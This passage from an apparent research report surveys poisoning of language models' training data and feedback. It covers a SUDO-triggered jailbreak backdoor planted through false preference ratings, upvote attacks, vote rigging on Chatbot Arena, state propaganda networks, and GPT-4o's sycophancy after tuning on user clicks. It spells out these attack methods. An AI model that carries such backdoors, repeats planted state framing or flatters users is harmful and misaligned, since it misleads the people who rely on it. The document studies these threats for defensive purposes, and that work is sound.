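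## Preference data and user feedback: experiments and recorded attacks

Tuning on clean data removed most of the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted during pretraining. An attacker who wants to change a chatbot's ordinary answers may therefore have more success poisoning the tuning data, because that dataset is far smaller and little further training follows. Their options depend on their role. Someone who adds records to a public dataset can write the question, both answers and the verdict on which answer is better. A paid rater may write the question and give the verdict, but a model writes the answers. A user with a free account can only type prompts and press thumbs up or thumbs down.

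### False verdicts from a rater

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater. They took a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. In some comparisons, they added "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the verdict so that the harmful answer was preferred. They then used the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback on Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request containing "SUDO".

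A small share of false comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward models. A model trained on clean data scored the safer answer higher in about 75 per cent of test pairs. When 0.5 per cent of the comparisons (212) were false, that figure fell to about 44 per cent on prompts with the trigger. With 4 per cent false, it fell to about 30 per cent. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed the same, so a developer's routine test would not have revealed the attack.

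The chatbot itself acquired the backdoor only when 5 per cent of the comparisons (about 2,100) were false, ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. This is probably because a rater cannot put a harmful answer into the last stage of training. The language model has to produce one itself before the corrupted reward model can give it a high score. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates false verdicts because honest raters disagree so often. Once acquired, though, the backdoor worked on topics that the poisoned comparisons had not covered. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not produce such a general backdoor.

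Poisoning 3 per cent of the data was enough to implant a backdoor in two variations of the experiment. In one, the developer went through the prompts twice during reinforcement learning. In the other, the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, and the resulting backdoor rarely worked on other subjects. The 13-billion-parameter model was no more resistant than the smaller one.

Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, because two passes at 3 per cent worked less well than one pass at 5 per cent. This is weak evidence against the finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning in pretraining takes a roughly fixed number of examples, whatever the size of the dataset. A second pass only repeats the same examples, and the dataset was the same size throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen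 if a developer added more honest comparisons.

### Planted answers in public datasets

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used poisoned data to make a model mention a chosen name favorably or unfavorably without any trigger. The names were Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, Refugees and Shell. Their attacker could add whole records, including the answers, to a public dataset. The team created these answers by having a language model revise good existing ones to mention the name with the desired attitude. Most of the poisoned records marked such an answer as better than an ordinary one or one with the opposite attitude.

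The team poisoned two datasets. One had 349,000 comparisons derived from votes on the discussion site Reddit, with 3,500 poisoned pairs (1 per cent). The other had 44,000 comparisons from Anthropic about helpfulness, to which the team added 2,000 poisoned pairs (4.6 per cent). A language model with 11 billion parameters then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the team trained the language model on the chosen answers. They repeated this cycle three times.

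They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more common from one cycle to the next and reached at least 10 per cent of the answers. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the final model included the name in at least 95 per cent of its answers, whereas in five of the attempts at criticism the rate never rose above 3 per cent.

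People would soon notice a chatbot that praised Shell in nearly every answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to certain kinds of question, but they did not test this. They showed that repeated selection by a poisoned reward model can greatly amplify the effect of a small amount of poisoned data, though not that the same amount could produce a subtle bias.

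An attacker can also influence preference data built from Reddit votes without going through an AI company, by using the same group of accounts to post replies and vote for them. A government that already does this to influence Reddit's readers may be creating training data for language models as a by-product.

Poisoning only one of the two models was much less effective. When a reward model trained on clean data chose among the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely picked the planted ones until they made up most of the choices. If a developer took the two models' training data from different sources, an attacker would therefore have to compromise both sources.

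### Thumbs up from an ordinary user

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) can only chat with the model and use the feedback buttons. The attacker can upvote a false statement only if the model makes it, so they ask the model to toss a coin to choose between a false reply and a true one. For example, the attacker invents an animal called a wag and tells the model to reply on heads that wags live in the African jungle, and on tails that no such species exists. The attacker then upvotes the false reply and downvotes the true one.

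The coin toss helps because of how the developer's training program uses the click. Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the program tries to reduce

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta(r-z_0)\big), \qquad r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

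Here $f$ is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The two probabilities of the answer come from the model in training ($\pi$) and from a frozen copy ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$). The baseline $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved from that copy overall, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A thumbs up therefore trains the model to make the answer more likely than it was originally. The coin toss leaves room for this increase because it puts the false sentence's probability nearer one half. If the user had ordered the model to say the sentence, its probability would already be close to 1.

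The models mostly followed the instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the attacker's sentence in 43 per cent of trials, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47 per cent and Zephyr-7B in 68 per cent. The researchers then tuned the two small models, which have about 7 billion parameters each, but could not tune GPT-5.

The main experiments mixed 200 poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B, first for choosing between a true and a false option (or safe and unsafe code), then for writing its own answer.

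| Planted behaviour | Tuning method | Attacker's option chosen | Planted content in free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | KTO | 51–65% | No clear change |
| Belief in an invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |
| False financial news | KTO | 80.7% | No clear change |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |

Before tuning, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5 per cent of the time. The coin toss alone raised this to 51 per cent, about the rate expected from random guessing, so the model no longer favoured either claim. Adding "What is a wag?" to the end of the attacker's prompt raised the rate to 65 per cent, probably because the model then linked the false answer to the question as well as to the coin toss. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

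The false financial news included a claim that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, had fallen by 9 per cent. Before the attack, the model chose such claims 34 per cent of the time. Even when the team mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model trained on them chose such claims 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, as it did for backdoors in pretraining.

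This conclusion may not carry over to a popular chatbot. The 10,000 ordinary ratings were mostly about other subjects, so they did not contradict the planted claim. On a real service, many honest users would also ask about the S&P 500 and upvote accurate answers. But no honest ratings would counter a false claim about a village that nobody else asks about, so feedback can have data voids, as web search does.

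The attack on facts was weak when the model answered open questions, which are most of what people ask chatbots. Even with 5,000 ratings, 40 per cent of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers when it had no options to choose from. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it produced the planted claims in 16 per cent of answers. The coin toss seems to be what limits the attack, because preference tuning itself can teach a model new facts. When the researchers wrote the false question-and-answer records themselves, as a dataset contributor could, 200 false records among 2,000 were enough for the model to repeat the false claim in 93 per cent of its answers to open questions.

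The insecure code was an exception. The attacker upvoted programs that switched off the check on a website's identity, and the tuned model then switched it off in 60 per cent of coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to make it contradict what it has learned. If so, a state would find it easier to promote an account of events already common in the pretraining corpus than to plant a new one, though nobody has tested this with political claims.

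In the two-option test, the rate under DPO was 11 per cent, far below the 51 to 65 per cent under KTO, although the paper describes the effects as comparable. Coin-toss prompts would also look odd to anyone who read the logs, but an attacker can vary the wording. The team tried several versions, such as picking a random number or playing a game, and the attack remained just as effective.

Coding assistants can give a stranger more control, because some of them learn from users' corrections, so a user who rewrites a suggestion is writing the training text. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on two systems they built from published designs. One system saved users' corrections and showed them to the model as examples when it received similar requests. The team planted corrections containing malicious instructions and got the model to suggest code that would run remote commands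 or open harmful websites. The other system continually trained its model on feedback, and a small number of crafted corrections gave the model a backdoor. The existing defences the team examined were ineffective.

Sun and colleagues also point out that attackers can submit several batches of samples, each made to satisfy a different set of possible filter rules, and check after the next update which batches had an effect. Someone who plants text for pretraining may wait a year or more to learn this.

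### Ratings that changed ChatGPT

These experiments matter only if developers train on users' clicks, and at least one developer has done so with visible results. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

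In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape the model's behaviour and admitted that it had given short-term feedback too much weight. OpenAI later explained, in a fuller account quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of people.

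The ratings that changed ChatGPT came from ordinary users who liked being praised, not from attackers, and there were enough of these users to push the model in the same direction everywhere. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how many accounts an attacker would need. It does show that ratings from the public could change a leading chatbot without the developer's checks catching the change. OpenAI found out quickly because the flattery was obvious, but a narrower bias would attract far fewer complaints.

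### False reports to spam filters

Spammers were attacking a similar feedback system in email long before chatbots had one. Email services train their filters on the messages that users mark as spam or move out of the junk folder. In a 2008 experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. An attacker could also design messages that made the filter block a particular email the victim was expecting.

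Real spammers preferred to corrupt the labels. In 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut spammer, accusing him of gaming the filter of Hotmail, its email service. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that phony accounts had marked his messages as "not spam". This Sybil attack on a feedback button worked because each false report helped more of his email reach real inboxes.

Other spammers took over real people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and identified 1.1 million accounts that criminals had probably hijacked to vote "not spam". Their method grouped accounts that voted alike. It wrongly flagged 0.17 per cent of accounts and found nearly ten times as many of these voters as earlier methods designed to catch accounts that send spam. This matters to AI developers because an account that otherwise behaves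 normally can still cast false votes.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The account is good evidence that attackers will poison feedback on a large scale when they stand to gain, but weaker evidence of how effective Google's defences were, because Bursztein worked on them and does not say how much extra spam got through.

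Gmail also had several advantages that a chatbot developer may lack. According to Bursztein, it combined several filters with a system that scored senders' reputations, so corrupting one of them was not enough to determine whether a message was marked as spam. For feedback in general, he recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute, comparing each new model's decisions with the old one's on the same traffic, and withholding any model that fails on a fixed set of cases with known answers. Staff can usually agree on whether a message is spam, but they would find it much harder to compile such cases about a disputed border or a recent massacre, and the test would miss a planted bias on a subject they had not thought of.

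Attackers have also used feedback to make good things look bad. Bursztein recounts that in 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in the Google and Apple app stores to bring down its score. A campaign to give a thumbs-down to chatbot answers that the attackers dislike would work the same way.

### Tay and the antivirus dispute

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of poisoned training than its fame suggests. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and designed it to learn from conversations. Within a day users had it posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. But some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to say, which required no learning. It is unclear how much of the rest came from poisoned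 training.

A disputed case from the antivirus industry involves companies instead of users. Antivirus makers share information about malicious files, and some used to accept one another's verdicts without checking them. In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Reuters), Menn (2015) reported that two former employees of the Moscow company Kaspersky Lab accused it of tricking rivals' products into classifying harmless files as malicious. They said this led some of the products to delete or disable important files on customers' computers. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. According to the same story in iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the former employees said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller firms for copying the company's work.

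Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false" in a statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015). Its chief executive added that the company had itself been a victim of such attacks. Krebs on Security (2015) then interviewed the head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, who said both companies had experimented with ways to expose firms that blindly trusted others' data. The public evidence doesn't settle who attacked whom.

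The weakness is undisputed, and AI developers share it when they tune models on the same public preference datasets. If each assumes that someone else has checked the records, one successful poisoning can affect them all.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where the public ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site scores every model by fitting the same formula that reward models use. Companies use a high rank as advertising, so they have a reason to cheat. The site has published large numbers of votes, which lets researchers simulate attacks without interfering with the real ranking.

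To manipulate a leaderboard based on users' votes, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that this is easy. Simple classifiers that counted the words in an answer recognised a chosen model with more than 95 per cent accuracy on the best prompts. In a simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 false votes. Because that model appeared in few of the contests, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them.

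*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can raise a chosen model's ranking by voting in almost every contest, including those between two other models. This works because the site calculates all the scores together. If the chosen model's closest rival loses to a third model, for example, the rival's score falls and the chosen model may overtake it. The team simulated the attack with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, the chosen models rose by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in contests that included the chosen model. A few hundred votes were enough for smaller gains.

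Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simplified the method in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026). Their attackers vote for the model they want to promote whenever it appears, and otherwise for the worse of the two answers. In a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, rigging fewer than 2,000 votes could lift many models two or three places. Adding up to 10,000 votes lifted some models by 15 places under this rule, and by 20 under a slower one that recalculated the scores before each vote.

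Some of the attacks require no false votes. Attackers can write every prompt in a language that the model they want to promote handles unusually well, and then vote honestly. They can also enter copies of a model that theirs usually beats but its rivals usually don't. Combining the methods raised one model by 45 places. A filter that looks for dishonest votes cannot catch someone who only chooses which questions to ask. A large group of accounts could also skew preference data this way, by flooding a chatbot with questions on which honest users happen to prefer the answers a government likes.

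Min and colleagues also tested defences. Suspending accounts that repeatedly cast the same vote removed 80 per cent of the gain from the crudest attack. A statistical test for unusual voters caught a more sophisticated attack until the attackers made about 20 per cent of their votes look normal. The test then caught only 20 per cent of the attackers, and the disguise reduced their gain by less than 15 per cent. Discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record still let the best attacks move the models they promoted up by six or seven places.

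These tests did not include all of the real site's defenses. Chatbot Arena already used bot protection, limits on voting speed and detection of malicious users, and its developers were adding logins and further checks when *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared in January 2025. The developers said then that they knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. The simulations therefore show how few votes an attacker needs after getting past the defenses, but provide much less evidence about how hard it is to get past them, which depends partly on the price of fake accounts. If a rigged vote also ends up in a public dataset, it can influence any model that a developer tunes on that dataset.

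### Paid raters and the absence of state cases

The developer or its contractor gives paid raters access, so they don't need fake accounts. In the data that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers. They suggest giving these jobs to different people, which would stop a single rater from choosing a trigger and then rewarding the harmful answer to it. Two raters working together could still do this, and a search for harmful text wouldn't expose them, since honest raters also write harmful prompts to teach the model to refuse.

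Corrupting a preference dataset would be a modest amount of work for a state. Suppose an attacker has to corrupt 5 per cent of 150,000 comparisons, the number reported for the Olmo 3 recipe. That is 7,500 false verdicts, which five corrupt raters judging 100 pairs a day each could produce in three working weeks. The 5 per cent figure comes from a different tuning method and much smaller datasets, so the true requirement could be much higher or lower. The attacker would also have to place or recruit raters on the right project, and quality checks might catch those who often disagreed with their colleagues. A careful rater could reduce that risk by answering honestly on everything except the few subjects the state cared about.

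None of these cases shows a state poisoning preference data. The spammers wanted money, the users who baited Tay seem mostly to have wanted amusement, and the accusation against Kaspersky Lab concerned commercial rivalry. The attacks on Chatbot Arena were only simulated. This is limited reassurance, because outsiders could hardly detect such an operation. The developer holds the click records, a labelling contractor may hold the raters' names, and neither has much reason to announce that a foreign government has tampered with its data.

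## State-written text found in training corpora and in models

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's preference data, but they can search Common Crawl and several public corpora built from it. Researchers have found state-written text in these corpora and traces of it in finished models. Some of it comes from websites that seem to exist mainly for machines to read, but far more comes from ordinary state media, which governments publish to persuade people.

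### The Pravda network

In February 2024 Viginum, a French government service that tracks foreign information operations, exposed a set of near-identical websites that republished pro-Russian material for European readers. The first five had posted more than 150,000 articles in under three months. Researchers call the sites the Pravda network, after the Russian word for "truth" in their web addresses.

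The sites consist entirely of items that software copies from Russian state outlets such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, then translates for each site's intended audience. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. By early 2025 the network had 97 sites, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Most were aimed at a country or language, and a few at an organisation or leader, such as NATO or the French president.

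The best-known figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate that the Alliance for Securing Democracy and others have repeated. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, counted what ten randomly chosen sites posted in 48 hours in January and February 2025, then scaled the average of 213 articles per site up to the whole network and a full year. A single Serbian-language site posted 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. But the sample also missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States posted 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined, so the group thinks its estimate is too low.

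Removing duplicates would leave far fewer of these articles in a training corpus, but translation partly gets around this. Deduplication programs compare wording, so they would treat the Estonian and Turkish versions of an article as different documents.

### Evidence that the network is meant for models

The American Sunlight Project suggested that the operators may have built the network to flood language models with pro-Russian text. Its main evidence was that the sites are hard for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. However, cheap automated sites are often badly made, and the group listed two other possible motives. The operators may want pro-Russian material in as many places as possible, or they may want readers to see the same claim on many sites, because repetition makes a claim seem truer.

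The network's English-language site also has a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes them easy for crawlers to copy. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape models' answers. The sitemap is weak evidence for this, since ordinary publishers use sitemaps to appear in search results. The wider operation has spread pro-Kremlin material since 2014, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), so shaping models' answers can't have been its original purpose. The operators could still have adopted that purpose later, when they expanded the network.

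The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American who lives in Moscow, telling a conference that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI". This is evidence that pro-Russian publicists had thought of influencing AI through its training data, but Dougan was not speaking for the people who run the Pravda sites.

### A disclosed contract to influence chatbots

The clearest evidence of intent concerns Israel. American law requires anyone doing political work for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file the contract. On 18 September 2025 Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered the company Clock Tower X to work for Israel. According to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025), the company agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT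 conversations", GPT being the name of OpenAI's models. Parscale later confirmed to the Washington Examiner, for *Israel funds front websites*, that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He defended the work as transparent.

The first contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). A later filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in all. Writing web pages costs much less than this, and most of the money may have been spent on other things. The 2026 filing describes every payment as digital advertising, and the original contract also promised 50 million views a month, mostly from young people on services such as TikTok.

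The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), a republished investigation by the news site Drop Site, puts the total at $46.5 million. It describes hundreds of blog posts on sites that mostly get a few hundred visitors a month. One post claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl.

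Parscale's team has said it is succeeding with popular chatbots but has declined to share data. Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's chatbot queries and training data also thought the campaign was working, although *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* calls the material "a drop in the bucket" of Common Crawl. If chatbots repeat these posts, they have probably found most of them through search, because the operation began in October 2025 and a post written then would have had little time to reach a model through pretraining.

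Israel has since paid for at least one similar project. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes work by Piro, a firm whose filings include a $900,000 invoice dated 30 April 2026.

These firms registered and file copies of their material, which gives developers some help in finding it. The U.S. Department of Justice lists new material from Clock Tower X about every second day in July 2026. Developers have no such filings for covert operations.

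### Planted pages in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab's April 2026 audit of propaganda in Common Crawl, reports that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's software had started to rank the site as more valuable. That would fit the crawler's preference for well-linked pages, since other sites were linking to Pravda pages by then. CheckFirst found Wikipedia articles that cited them. A Wikipedia editor who relies on a Pravda page can also repeat its claims in the article, and the claims can then enter corpora that exclude the Pravda site.

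DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned any propaganda. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large untuned model that will continue almost any text. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and compared the continuation with the original. It could not test Llama fairly on Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer.

| Source | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
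|---|---|---|
| RT article of January 2023 on alleged US-Ukrainian biological weapons laboratories | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| RRN, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No text reproduced |
| Articles on sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Pages archived without their text | No text reproduced |
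| Chinese state television press release on a Glassbridge site | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The Glassbridge articles did not reach the model because the firms' pages load them with JavaScript, which Common Crawl does not run. The advertisements that Graf and colleagues looked for also load through code that it does not run. This offers little lasting protection, because a web designer who knows about the problem can avoid it in an afternoon. The press releases on the same sites were plain text, and one that advertised a documentary about the Iraq War did reach the model.

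The results for RT and RRN are harder to interpret. DFRLab rightly concludes that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model was trained on it. But models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that occur many times, so Llama may have been trained on thousands of RRN pages, once each, without being able to reproduce any of them. Other websites often copy RT, so the model may have learned the RT article from those copies. A model that can continue an article also won't necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks about laboratories in Ukraine.

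DFRLab acknowledges that this kind of test can't reconstruct a training corpus and that Llama 3.1 is about two generations old, but its prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models goes further than its evidence. It cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but those documents trained the model to output gibberish in response to a trigger, not to adopt a belief. The 40,000 Pravda pages would make up 0.002 per cent of a single two-billion-page snapshot. If they survived filtering at the same rate as the ordinary pages in the study by Graf and colleagues, about 2,900 would remain. It is not yet known whether shifting a model's beliefs takes a fixed number of documents, in which case 2,900 could be plenty, or a fixed share of the corpus, in which case 2,900 would be almost nothing.

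### Chinese state text in training data

In May 2026 *Nature* published *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues. They looked for the effects of state media in general, without assuming that anyone meant to influence a model. Their evidence comes from six studies, five of them about China.

The first study measured how much Chinese state text a public corpus contains. The team collected about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then compared both sets with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl. To compare two documents, they counted every five-word sequence in each and calculated

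$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the number of times sequence $i$ occurs in the first and second document. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. For two documents of equal length that never repeat themselves, this means that a fifth of their five-word sequences are the same.

By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched state text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the keyword, whereas documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. There were 41 times as many matched documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison somewhat overstates the relative prevalence of state text, because it counts state text copied anywhere on the web but only those Wikipedia pages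 on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from pages whose owners had copied the state's wording or drawn on the same source. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would therefore still have collected most of the matching documents.

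The second study tested whether commercial models had learned this wording. The team picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the state texts and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. A further check showed that the state phrases were not simply easier to predict. The companies don't publish their training data, so this is the best available evidence that it included state wording, though it can't show which pages the wording came from.

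### From training data to answers

The third study tested whether state text changes a model's answers. The team took Llama 2 13B, whose training data contained very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 more Chinese documents. One copy was trained on articles scripted by the government, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary web pages from CulturaX. The team then tuned every copy on the same English conversations and asked it about Chinese politics. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a copy without the extra documents.

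After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80 per cent of the questions in Chinese. All three kinds of document made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on all 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the articles' simplified Chinese.

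This seems to contradict Graf and colleagues, who found that tuning removed most of the preferences they had planted in pretraining. But the training differed in ways that favour a stronger effect here. The state articles came after the rest of pretraining and made up all of the new training data. The tuning that followed was in English, so it gave the model little training in answering differently in Chinese. The two teams also measured different things. A rate of 80 per cent means that most answers moved in the government's favour, but it doesn't measure how far they moved. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of how the influence could work, and they don't claim that it imitates how a company trains a model.

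The fourth study tested commercial models for the same pattern. If state media influences them through Chinese text, the same question should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, with one translated to hide its original language. They rated the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time for other questions, which was no different from chance. In a larger test with a language model as the judge, the rate for questions about China was 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. It was 68.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus.

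In the fifth study, the team replaced its own questions with ones that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same bias. Most of the real questions came from the WildChat conversations. In half of the Chinese political requests the team sampled there, users asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document. These users may then publish the model's answer under their own names.

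The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. The team chose countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of their national language's speakers, because most text in that language is likely to come from there. They asked about each country's leaders and institutions in both English and the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more likely to favour the government. In the countries with the most press freedom, there was little difference, or a slight one in the opposite direction.

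The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, but newer, better models show the same pattern after two more years of safety work. Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the main tests on current models in 2026. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the authors' account in Good Authority, shows the pattern for GPT-5.5. Every current model Messing tested still favoured the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, and the new models completed far more of the memorised phrases than the old ones.

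A government that regulates the developer can have a stronger influence. When the team compared Chinese-language answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99 per cent of the questions. Answers from its successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, strongly favour China in English as well. State text in the training data seems to have had its clearest effect in the state's own language.

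### Other explanations

The researchers concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best accounts for the results together. The simplest alternative is that Chinese speakers write more favourably about China, whether or not the state tells them to. The Llama experiment supports this to some extent, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. But scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones about similar events, so the state's wording probably adds to the effect. Censors also remove criticism from ordinary Chinese pages, which can make a model more favourable even if the state writes nothing to replace it.

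A chatbot may also tailor its answers to what people who use the question's language would probably like to hear. That could explain the bias in Chinese, but it fits the 37-country comparison less well. Such tailoring should produce flattering answers about the user's country in Norwegian as much as in Turkmen, but the models mostly did not give such answers for the freest countries.

Another possibility is that models are blander and more positive in languages with little training data, many of which are spoken in countries with little press freedom. The researchers tested this by asking the same kinds of question about the United States and China in each language, and the pattern did not appear. Differences in how companies tune their models for each language are harder to rule out, because companies publish little about this. Countries with a controlled press also differ from free ones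 in wealth and in how much their people write online, and a correlation across 37 countries cannot separate all of these causes.

None of this shows that a government set out to influence a model. The researchers believe the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional", and the dates support them. The newest crawled text in CulturaX comes from a collection released in early 2023, months after ChatGPT appeared, so hardly any of the matching documents can have been written with chatbots in mind. Institutions other than state media may have similar effects. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the team found signs that public health agencies influence models' answers in the agencies' own languages.

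The results could still encourage governments to try to influence models deliberately. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a great deal of text, repeats key phrases consistently, and writes in a language few people outside its country use. A government that controls its national press often meets all three conditions already. The Pravda network meets the first two, but in English and other widely used languages its pages compete with a vast amount of other text.

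### State media from 136 countries

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) covers far more governments than the *Nature* study and identifies state text by its web address rather than its wording. The team found the websites of outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control their state and public media. They then extracted every page from those sites in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two filtered corpora built from Common Crawl, which yielded 118 million articles in 114 languages. They counted an outlet as controlled if the government decides what it publishes and as independent if it does not, as with the BBC.

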